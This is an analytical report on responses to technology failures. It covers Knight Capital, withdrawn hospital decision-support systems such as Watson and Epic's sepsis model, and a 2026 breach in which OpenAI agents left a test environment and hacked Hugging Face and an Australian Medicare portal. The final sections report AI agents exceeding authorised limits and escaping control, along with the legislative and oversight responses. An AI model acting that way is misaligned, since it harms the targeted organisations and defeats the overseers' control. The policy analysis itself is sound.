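### What the loss taught other firms

On 6 August 2012 a group of investors put $400 million into Knight. Their new shares made up about 73 per cent of the company, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group notice regarding capital infusion transaction and reliance*. Knight said it might not have survived without the money. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported that the failure had cost existing shareholders 70 per cent of their equity. Eleven months later Knight merged with GETCO, one of the investors, and the trading firm Virtu bought the combined company in 2017.

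Schapiro told the roundtable that the prospect of such a loss, "more than anything", was a wake-up call to the industry. The $12 million penalty added less than 3 per cent to what Knight had already lost. Two days after the failure, trading firms' associations acknowledged in Mondo Visione's *FIA PTG And FIA EPTA Issue Statement* (2012) that new technology had brought new risks. Their statement shows that they were concerned, but not that any firm changed its controls.

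Regulators' decisions contributed to the size of Knight's loss. WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda* reported that the SEC refused to reverse Knight's erroneous trades. Under the cancellation rules that followed the flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. Goldman Sachs lost much less in 2013, partly because options exchanges cancelled many of its trades. A firm that expects to bear its losses has a stronger reason to check its software, so what firms learned from Knight's loss can't be entirely separated from the effect of the rules.

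Fear of a similar loss was clearly not enough to make every firm fix its controls. Goldman's error came a year after Knight's, and Merrill's limits remained far too high during the same period. Managers at both firms must have known about Knight, but knowing that a rival had nearly collapsed did not show them which of their own limits were wrong. The SEC's findings were more useful for that, because other brokers could learn from them to look for unused code, unchecked servers and limits that could not stop an order. But the SEC published them more than 14 months after the failure, and until then other firms had only a partial account of what to check.

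## Rejection by users: withdrawn clinical decision support systems

In hospitals, the people who use a system can often force its withdrawal by refusing to work with it. An order-entry system does nothing unless doctors enter their orders, and an alert has no effect if they close it unread. Doctors also judge software by its everyday performance, so delays and useless warnings can lead them to reject a system that has never caused a serious accident.

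### Cedars-Sinai's nine years without order entry

In October 2002 Cedars-Sinai introduced Patient Care Expert, which it had developed itself. Doctors entered orders for drugs and tests on a computer, and the software warned them about unusual doses and dangerous combinations. In January 2003 more than 400 doctors voted to urge the hospital to halt the system until it had fixed the problems, and the hospital suspended it, according to Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003). One heart failure patient had reportedly gone without his pills until he mentioned them to a nurse, and a baby had received a local anaesthetic for circumcision a day early. Hospital officials denied that the system was unsafe but agreed that it was slow and hard to use. Neither side published error rates from before and after the launch, so it is unclear whether care became more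 or less safe.

Doctors complained mainly about how long the system took to use and the warnings it gave, according to NBC News' *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper*. A lung specialist said that a task he used to finish in three minutes on paper now took 30 to 40. Another doctor timed colleagues with a stopwatch to prove that they were exaggerating. The hospital had involved only a fraction of its 2,000 doctors in the design, gave doctors too little training and switched the system on everywhere at once. Many doctors had private practices, so managers could not simply order them to keep using it.

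Some of the warnings were unhelpful. When an infectious disease specialist ordered 1 gram of the antibiotic vancomycin, the software rejected the order because the recommended dose was 928 milligrams, although pharmacies supply the drug in multiples of 250 milligrams. But the software also caught real errors. One veteran doctor had been prescribing ten times the right dose of a drug for 20 years, and nurses had quietly corrected it each time. When the software flagged the dose, he assumed the software was wrong.

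Doctors backed out of 35 per cent of the orders that triggered alerts, which the hospital's medical director of information services took as a sign that the system was preventing harm. The figure is weaker evidence of this than it appears, because it presumably includes doctors who gave up on a good order or cancelled it to enter it another way. Still, if only a tenth of the abandoned orders were dangerous, about one alert in 30 stopped a dangerous order.

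Cedars-Sinai could have tried a narrower response than suspension. Ozdas and Miller (2007), in *Care Provider Order Entry (CPOE)*, estimate that designers can get 80 to 90 per cent of an order-entry system right in advance and discover the rest only when clinicians use it on real patients. At their own hospital, Vanderbilt, surgeons complained that entering orders was delaying operations. The hospital let them write routine orders on paper for ward secretaries to enter, but encouraged them to enter drug orders themselves, because those benefited most from the safety checks. At Cedars-Sinai, however, suspension was easy to defend because the software was clumsy and 400 doctors were in revolt.

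The length of the suspension is harder to defend. A year later, the hospital's board put order entry on hold until at least 2006, according to California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*. Order entry returned on 2 March 2012, more than nine years after the suspension. The hospital's chief information officer, Darren Dworkin, told HIStalk (2012) that use passed 90 per cent on the first weekend and was still that high five months later.

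According to Dworkin, the hospital learned a lot from the failure. The first time, it had planned to move on from each pilot whatever the result. The second time, it installed the software in seven phases, with time between them to change course. More than 200 people at a time worked through the design in a hotel ballroom. The hospital also bought its software from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, because it had concluded that hospitals struggle to keep the big development teams that good clinical software needs. At first, it held back most of the warnings to avoid driving doctors away again, even though the warnings had been one of the main reasons for installing the original system.

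It is hard to say what patients lost, because nobody counted the prescribing errors that order entry would have caught in the nine years Cedars-Sinai went without it. In 2007 the newborn twins of the actor Dennis Quaid received about a thousand times the intended dose of heparin, a blood thinner, at the hospital. Order entry would probably not have prevented this, because staff had stocked the wrong vials, but the bedside barcode scanning that the hospital later introduced might have. Part of the delay may have been sensible. Howard Landa, a doctor and computing specialist, thinks order-entry software stagnated for decades and improved markedly only shortly before Cedars-Sinai went back to it.

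### Whether other hospitals held back

David Brailer, the federal official in charge of health information technology, called Cedars-Sinai the worst case he had seen. The failure there became a standard cautionary tale, but there is little sign that it led other hospitals to delay their own systems.

Order entry was already rare. Ozdas and Miller cite a 2002 survey in which 9.6 per cent of US hospitals had it, and NBC News gives a figure of about 6 per cent for 2005. The definitions probably differ, so the figures do not show a decline. eWeek reported a 2004 study of 26 hospitals in which five had fully introduced order entry, three had tried and abandoned it, and almost half had set aside resources but not yet started. A study of a single point in time cannot show whether the last group was hesitating because of Cedars-Sinai or just taking the usual time for such projects.

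Some hospitals went ahead with order entry. The University of Kentucky's hospitals began using it in 2003, the year Cedars-Sinai suspended its system, according to InformationWeek's *University of Kentucky HealthCare Revamps Order Sets*. Childrens Hospital Los Angeles, in the same city as Cedars-Sinai, was soon preparing a system meant to be among the most sophisticated anywhere, according to Los Angeles Business Journal's *Doctors Making Transition Into Paperless World*.

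In 2001 Landa introduced order entry on one unit at Loma Linda University Medical Center, also in California, and soon took it down because physicians complained about the extra work, according to Versel in *CPOE far from the debacle it once was*. The fault was much the same as at Cedars-Sinai, but few people heard about it. Brailer estimated that up to 30 per cent of electronic record projects failed, so a cautious hospital had plenty of reasons to wait even without the example of Cedars-Sinai.

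The biggest influence on adoption was probably the payments Congress offered hospitals from 2009 for making "meaningful use" of electronic records. Dworkin called the programme a very important catalyst for the country, although Cedars-Sinai's own plans predated it.

### False alerts in the heart failure pilot

In the summer of 2006, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) tried a much smaller system at one of its community hospitals. US hospitals must report how well they follow certain standards of care for heart failure. One is that patients whose hearts pump weakly should receive one of two types of drug, an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, unless there is a recorded reason not to. UPMC's software was supposed to recognise heart failure patients during their stay and remind their doctors.

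*Analysis of a Failed Clinical Decision Support System* (Wadhwa, Fridsma and colleagues, 2008) describes a system with five hand-written rules. The rules looked for signs of heart failure, such as a past diagnosis or a single dose of an intravenous diuretic, in patients not yet taking either recommended drug. If a rule fired, an alert appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart. The doctor was supposed to fill in a form confirming or denying heart failure, return to the alert, open a second form from a menu and order the drug there.

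Doctors complained at once. UPMC switched off the rule that triggered most alerts after three weeks and withdrew the whole system within eight. Wadhwa and colleagues then compared the software's log with the records of every patient whose main diagnosis at discharge was heart failure:

| | Main diagnosis was heart failure | Main diagnosis was something else |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the patient | 54 | 449 |
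| Software did not flag the patient | 14 | Unknown |

The table leaves out 44 heart failure patients who were already taking one of the drugs and needed no reminder. Two measures follow from it:

- Sensitivity, the share of relevant patients whom the software found, was 54 / (54 + 14) = 0.79.
- Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who were relevant, was 54 / (54 + 449) = 0.11.

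For each patient it flagged correctly, the software flagged about eight others. Yet the rules need not have been especially bad, because predictive value depends heavily on how common a condition is. If *p* is the share of patients who have it,

predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)],

where specificity is the share of unaffected patients whom the software correctly leaves alone. The pilot's specificity is unknown because nobody counted those patients. Suppose that it was 0.80. Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

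| Patients with the condition | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 194 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 79 | 180 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 237 | 140 | 0.63 |

The software performs equally well in all three rows. When only 3 per cent of patients have the condition, even a small error rate among the other 97 per cent means that the software flags far more patients without the condition than with it. A developer who tests an alert on a sample in which a third of the patients have the condition will therefore find it more reliable than doctors on an ordinary ward will.

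Some of the 449 patients did have heart failure, but as a secondary diagnosis. Hospital coders make that distinction only after discharge, so the software could hardly have made it in advance, and a doctor might have found the alert reasonable. But counting patients understates the nuisance. The rules fired 3,023 times for the 449, nearly seven times per patient, though some firings may not have produced a separate alert. A doctor who closed an alert without filling in the form could get it again the next time they opened the chart.

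Such repetition leads to alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant warnings start to dismiss all of them. The doctors also learned that they could stop the alerts by completing the first form, whether or not they went on to the second, where the drug was. Of 16 patients whose heart failure doctors confirmed, six left hospital without the drug or a recorded reason for omitting it. The doctors knew from experience that the software usually flagged the wrong patients, so it would be a stretch to call their response algorithm aversion.

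UPMC kept many of the rules but changed who saw the results. The software now sorted patients into "possible" and "no" heart failure and sent a daily list of the possible ones to a case manager, who read their records and contacted a doctor only if something was missing. Compliance with the standards rose above 95 per cent, compared with 60 to 90 per cent across UPMC's hospitals before the pilot, when a nurse searched the records by hand. Wadhwa and colleagues report no control group, so other efforts to improve care may have contributed.

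A case manager can tolerate a predictive value of 0.11. The pilot flagged 503 patients in about seven weeks, or ten a day, which one person whose job is to check records can review. Sending the same ten names to various busy doctors, several times each, was enough to make the system fail. Because a case manager could dismiss false alarms with little effort, UPMC could also use broader rules, which would miss fewer patients.

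Alerts to doctors can still work if the software has already identified the right patients. *Digital Solutions to Optimize Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy Prescriptions in Heart Failure Patients* describes a later trial, PROMPT-HF, of 1,310 outpatients who all had the relevant type of heart failure, so doctors did not have to work out whether the diagnosis applied. After 30 days, 26 per cent of patients whose doctors received alerts were on more of the recommended drugs, compared with 19 per cent in the other group. The paper's figures imply that one extra patient was prescribed more of these drugs for every 14 whose doctors were alerted.

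### Watson for Oncology

IBM promoted Watson for Oncology as software that drew on masses of medical literature and data to recommend cancer treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, found that the recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. The doctors told IBM's engineers how they would treat particular kinds of patients. Watson did not learn from whether patients lived or died, and it searched the literature only for articles to accompany the advice.

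People often confuse this product with a separate project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which began working with IBM on its own adviser in 2012. MD Anderson spent $62.1 million before abandoning the project, and auditors found that it had skirted the University of Texas's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017). The project's leader, Lynda Chin, told STAT that the software had trouble with the abbreviations and mistakes in medical records, and that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which subgroups responded to which treatment. Doctors did not force the project to close. Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reported that the hospital was inviting bids from new partners for similar work and had not excluded IBM.

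Watson for Oncology lost its users. A Danish hospital decided not to buy it after finding that it agreed with the hospital's doctors in only about 33 per cent of cases. Elsewhere agreement was as high as 96 per cent for some cancers. IBM's customers presented this as a success, but specialists gain little from software that nearly always repeats their own view. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details. In a case there that STAT's reporters watched, Watson recommended a treatment the oncologists had already identified. It seems to have been more useful in hospitals with few specialists, and many doctors in India and Southeast Asia said it saved them time.

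In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the slides attributed the errors to training on a few hypothetical patients and a few specialists' preferences. In the best-known example, which was apparently a test case, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely and Watson suggested a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. Fortune (2018) reported that IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date, and that no patients had been harmed.

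The training cases are the most likely source of the unsafe advice, but they do not explain why specialists had so little use for the correct advice. Training on more real patients would have made Watson a better copy of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, which is of limited value to a hospital with different drugs, guidelines and budgets. The larger fault was therefore designing Watson to imitate experts instead of to learn from patients' outcomes. Marketing put the product into more than 50 hospitals before anybody had tested whether patients did better with it, though it did not make any recommendation worse. A senior doctor at Jupiter was telling patients that Watson gave them a worldwide consultation. Doctors would probably have accepted the extra typing if the software had given them new information.

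By 2018, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to MM+M. IBM sold much of its health business to an investment firm in 2022. Other developers had little evidence to learn from. The frankest assessment was in slides that IBM had not meant to publish, and the studies that STAT found were conference abstracts, all but one of which came from paying customers or were co-written by IBM staff.

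### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplied Cedars-Sinai's second system, also offered a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts because the arrival of Covid-19 patients was causing too many false ones.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the same university published the first large independent test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021. They checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7 per cent.

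| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays flagged | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Predictive value | 12% |
| Flagged sepsis cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly | 183 |

The predictive value was almost the same as in the heart failure pilot, but this model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The last row matters most to a doctor, since an alert about a patient already on antibiotics changes little. Only one in 38 flagged hospital stays was a case of sepsis that doctors had been slow to treat.

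Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. It also pointed to a study by Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina, that associated the model with 4 per cent fewer deaths among sepsis patients. Tuning does matter, because a lower threshold catches more cases and a higher one causes fewer false alarms, but it cannot explain the main result of the study by Wong and colleagues. They found a 0.63 probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The figure covers all possible thresholds, so choosing a better one would not raise it.

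Part of the gap arose because Epic's model counted a doctor's order for antibiotics among the signs of sepsis, so it could score well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having it. A 2024 Michigan study tested this by using only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model then ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it just 53 per cent of the time.

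In October 2022, STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, relied less on doctors' orders and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. By then, Epic had accepted much of the criticism it had disputed 16 months earlier. Doctors at Cedars-Sinai and in Pittsburgh could tell within days that something was wrong with their systems. With Epic's model, nurses could recognize a false alert, but nobody on a ward could tell when the model had failed to send one, so it took an outside study of the records to expose the missed cases.

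### Federal rules on decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software from the medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption has four conditions. For example, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let health professionals review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

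In September 2022 the FDA published guidance that interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software that gave a single recommendation, or raised an alarm about an urgent condition such as sepsis, would generally count as a device. The agency worried mainly about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, especially under time pressure. Some companies and politicians objected that the conditions went beyond the law and discouraged new products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

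The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comments. Its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. It did not define "clinically appropriate" (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). Software that predicts imminent events remains a regulated device, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, so a sepsis alarm probably still falls under the device rules.

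Separate rules concerned transparency. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the record software that most US hospitals use. From January 2025 it required certified software with predictive tools to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, including the data behind it, how its developer had validated it and how well it performed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives sepsis alerts as an example of the tools covered.

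ONC decided to abolish these "model cards" less than two years later. Its December 2025 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have dropped 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 drops only 14, but it still abolishes the model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

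| Measure | Link to a particular failure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cures Act exemption, 2016 | None: it came before the reports on Watson and the sepsis study | In force |
| FDA guidance, 2022 | Weak: it rested on automation bias in general | Replaced |
| ONC model cards, 2025 | Plausible: they required what outsiders had lacked for the sepsis model | In force for a few more weeks |
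| FDA guidance, 2026 | None: it aimed to reduce regulation | In force, but not legally binding |
| ONC's final rule, 2026 | None: it aimed to reduce costs | Takes effect from 27 December, with some parts on 1 January 2027 |

The link between the sepsis study and the model cards is the most plausible one, but it is uncertain because officials and researchers had many other reasons to want information about predictive tools. If the study did help bring about the model cards, its influence on federal rules lasted about two years.

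ONC's argument about usefulness is hard to assess after so short a trial. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the savings from the whole rule, and the model cards account for only part of them. A large university hospital can do without the cards because it can test a model on tens of thousands of its own patients, as Michigan did. A small hospital cannot run such a test, and it has less power to demand the same information in a contract. Even so, the cards would have been a poor substitute for outside tests, because developers fill them in, and Epic's own figures for its sepsis model were much too favourable.

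### When withdrawal leads to redesign

Cedars-Sinai and UPMC both later introduced better systems, whereas Watson for Oncology had no real successor. The hospitals had a reason to try again because, after they switched off their software, doctors still prescribed wrong doses and heart failure patients still left without the right drugs. IBM lacked that reason, since it could sell its health business and leave cancer treatment to the oncologists, who had managed without Watson before.

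UPMC took much less time than Cedars-Sinai because it had risked less. It had tried its rules at one hospital to decide whether to extend them, so stopping was a result of the pilot rather than a humiliation. It also had a log of every rule that fired, and the people who analysed the log could change the software. Cedars-Sinai had spent a reported $34 million, a figure its officials disputed, and had set more than 400 of its doctors against the project. The nine-year gap was probably at least partly an over-correction, since the hospital could have brought back drug order entry on a few wards much earlier. The hospital still learned from the failure. It presented its findings about what had gone wrong at a conference in 2004, as eWeek's *CPOE Failure Offers Lessons* (2004) reported, and applied many of the lessons in 2012.

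Open revolt by doctors forces a hospital to find out what is wrong with its software, but if they merely click alerts away, the software stays on, its maker can count the hospital as a satisfied customer, and nobody investigates. Published research does little to explain why systems fail. *Benefits of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of systems for managing chronic diseases, found that only 7 studies, or 14 per cent, reported a failure, and that these gave too little detail to show why. Wadhwa and colleagues' account of their own failed pilot is valuable mainly because few hospitals have published such accounts.

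## Legislation after a shock: policy windows and the 2026 Hugging Face breach

Congress passed no law in response to Tay, the Tempe death, Knight's loss or the withdrawal at Cedars-Sinai. Disasters usually don't lead to legislation, and political scientists have spent decades studying why a few do. They gained a new case to study in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

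### Kingdon's streams and Birkland's focusing events

John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why governments take up some issues and leave others alone. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three streams that run largely independently of one another:

- In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a matter for government, because of a worrying statistic, complaints about an existing programme or a crisis.
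- In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and revise them for years, whether or not anybody in power is interested.
- In the political stream, the public mood shifts, elections change who holds office, and organised interests gain or lose strength.

A law becomes possible when a problem, a proposal and favourable politics come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. The people who connect them, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, keep a favoured proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has just caught the government's attention. The text of a law may therefore owe little to the disaster that got it passed. A window may close because officials decide they have dealt with the problem, because they fail to agree and give up, or because other news takes over.

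Kingdon found that a crisis rarely put a subject on the agenda unless it confirmed something people already suspected or came along with similar events.

Thomas Birkland studied such crises more closely in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Officials therefore cannot settle the matter quietly first. He called such events "potential" because it becomes clear only later whether they focused anyone's attention.

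For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade without agreeing on a law, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in March 1989. Birkland also found that organised experts matter. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to press for better preparation, whereas hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates and led mainly to debates about relief.

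### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area, according to an Option Space essay on whether warning shots lead to international agreements. (In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible.) The federal regulator made major reforms to operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body by the end of the year. Other countries sent observers and changed some of their practices, but they signed no treaty, since the accident had harmed nobody abroad.

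Three Mile Island is also a standard example of over-correction. US regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012, and if coal plants supplied the power instead, their pollution probably killed far more people than the accident did. But American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, so the accident worsened an existing decline.

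The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within five months of the explosion, governments had agreed two binding conventions, on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and on helping them afterwards. The Option Space attributes this speed largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already counted the Soviet Union as a member and employed staff who could draft a treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan, so severity alone does not determine how governments respond.

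The Option Space concludes that a shock is most likely to lead to an international agreement when its cause is clear, its harm crosses borders, an institution and a workable solution are ready, and governments' interests align. These conditions were drawn from a handful of famous cases, so they would be expected to fit those cases. In 2026 the cause was clear because OpenAI admitted it, and at least one of the related incidents crossed a border. But AI had no body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the US government opposed binding rules, so national measures were much more likely than a treaty.

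### The responses from July to December 2026

The breach fits Birkland's definition closely. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* noted that it was the first publicly known attack of its kind that AI agents had designed and carried out themselves. The damage was limited, but the breach made greater harm easy to imagine. Hugging Face had reported an intrusion on 16 July and suspected an AI agent, but most lawmakers seem to have learned whose agents were responsible on 21 July, at the same time as the public.

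| Date (2026) | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models caused the breach | Company statement |
| 23 July | House members introduce a bill for a federal power to halt models and propose another for accredited audits | Proposed |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies publish a letter on pacing AI development | Request |
| 31 July and 10 August | House members write to OpenAI | Request |
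| August and September | Alabama and California issue subpoenas | Binding, under existing law |
| 26 August | OpenAI reports on the breach and says that its largest planned training run is on hold | Voluntary |
| Mid-September | The Senate blocks a bill for an emergency shutdown button | Proposed |
| 26 and 28 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models, then delays a release | Voluntary |
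| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord with the White House | Voluntary |
| October and November | Anthropic and OpenAI give outside assessors access to their work | Voluntary |
| 10 November | Australia announces a planned AI regulator and accepts 18 recommendations | Government policy, with laws still to come |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Undecided case, under existing law |
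| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord | Voluntary |

Congress reacted first. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). One such emergency would be a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. On the same day, six House members from both parties proposed requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill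 switch'*, 2026).

The letters from Congress mostly asked for facts. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing (House Homeland Security Democrats, 2026). In a longer letter, 29 Democrats asked OpenAI 23 questions and called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). They asked, for example, how often in the past year an agent inside the company had exceeded its authorised limits, and whom OpenAI had told.

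In their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees instead asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter came out a week after the disclosure, so work on it may have started earlier.

OpenAI itself slowed its model development more than once. After the breach, it paused part of the training of its latest models while it improved security and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 26 September, it announced a pause in training its most advanced models after finding that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. Two days later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*. By mid-November,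 OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Outside assessors also gained more access to the laboratories. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for safer development. Giella (2026) reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. In October Anthropic said it had given such access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Both companies allow the assessors to publish their findings but can remove confidential information.

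### What had become law by early December

None of the bills in Congress had become law. In mid-September, senators had three AI bills before them and no date for a vote on any, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). They were John Kennedy's shutdown bill, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. Kennedy, a Republican, then tried to pass his by unanimous consent, but the Senate blocked it, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). A single senator can block such a request, so its failure is weak evidence of how many would have voted for the bill.

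The obstacle was mainly political. In Kingdon's terms, there was a recognized problem and there were proposals to address it, but political conditions did not favor action. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but no quick way of doing it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of agreement partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

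The November elections may have changed that. Democrats won the House and the Senate, and some advocates expect them to make AI safety a priority. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that a federal standard is now possible. But before the election, Trump threatened to veto the Democrats' legislation. Bills also expire when a Congress ends, so unless Congress passes the July and September bills in the last weeks of the year, sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027.

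The most important federal response was a voluntary White House accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. When the accord was announced, Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

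The accord had no dates until December. Each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have a board committee review its compliance by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it learned whether its controls worked.

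The only measures with legal force against OpenAI came from states using existing laws. Fifteen state attorneys general asked the company on 3 August to preserve its records, and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Dempsey, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, issued his own subpoena and sued in November. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and that its promises about safety deceived people. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up its profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

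If the court accepts the argument about deception, a company that voluntarily and publicly pledged an audit under the accord, then did not carry one out, could face a similar claim.

### Why Australia moved faster

On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The breach happened on 18 June. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

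Less than seven weeks later, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could fine companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. It also published 18 recommendations from a review it had ordered because of the breach, and said it had accepted and begun to carry out all of them. Albanese himself called the direct effects of the breach minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

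In Australia, the three streams were already close together. The government had been preparing AI laws to start in 2027 and had recently regulated American technology companies against Washington's wishes. It was also the victim. In the United States, the administration opposed regulation, and the victim was a private company that did not ask for it.

The review seems to have affected the content of Australia's plans as well as their timing. It suggested a new offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Hacking laws generally depend on what a person knew or meant to do, but in this breach no person had meant to hack anything. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, raised the same difficulty in the United States, in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* The proposed offence would address this gap, which an ordinary hack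 would not have exposed. However, the accepted recommendation was only to consider options for reforming the criminal law, so the offence may never exist.

### How much the breach caused

Much of the American response was under way before 21 July. Anthropic's Mythos model, introduced in April, was so good at finding security weaknesses that it alarmed intelligence officials and financial regulators. The administration began to move away from its hands-off approach at that point, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

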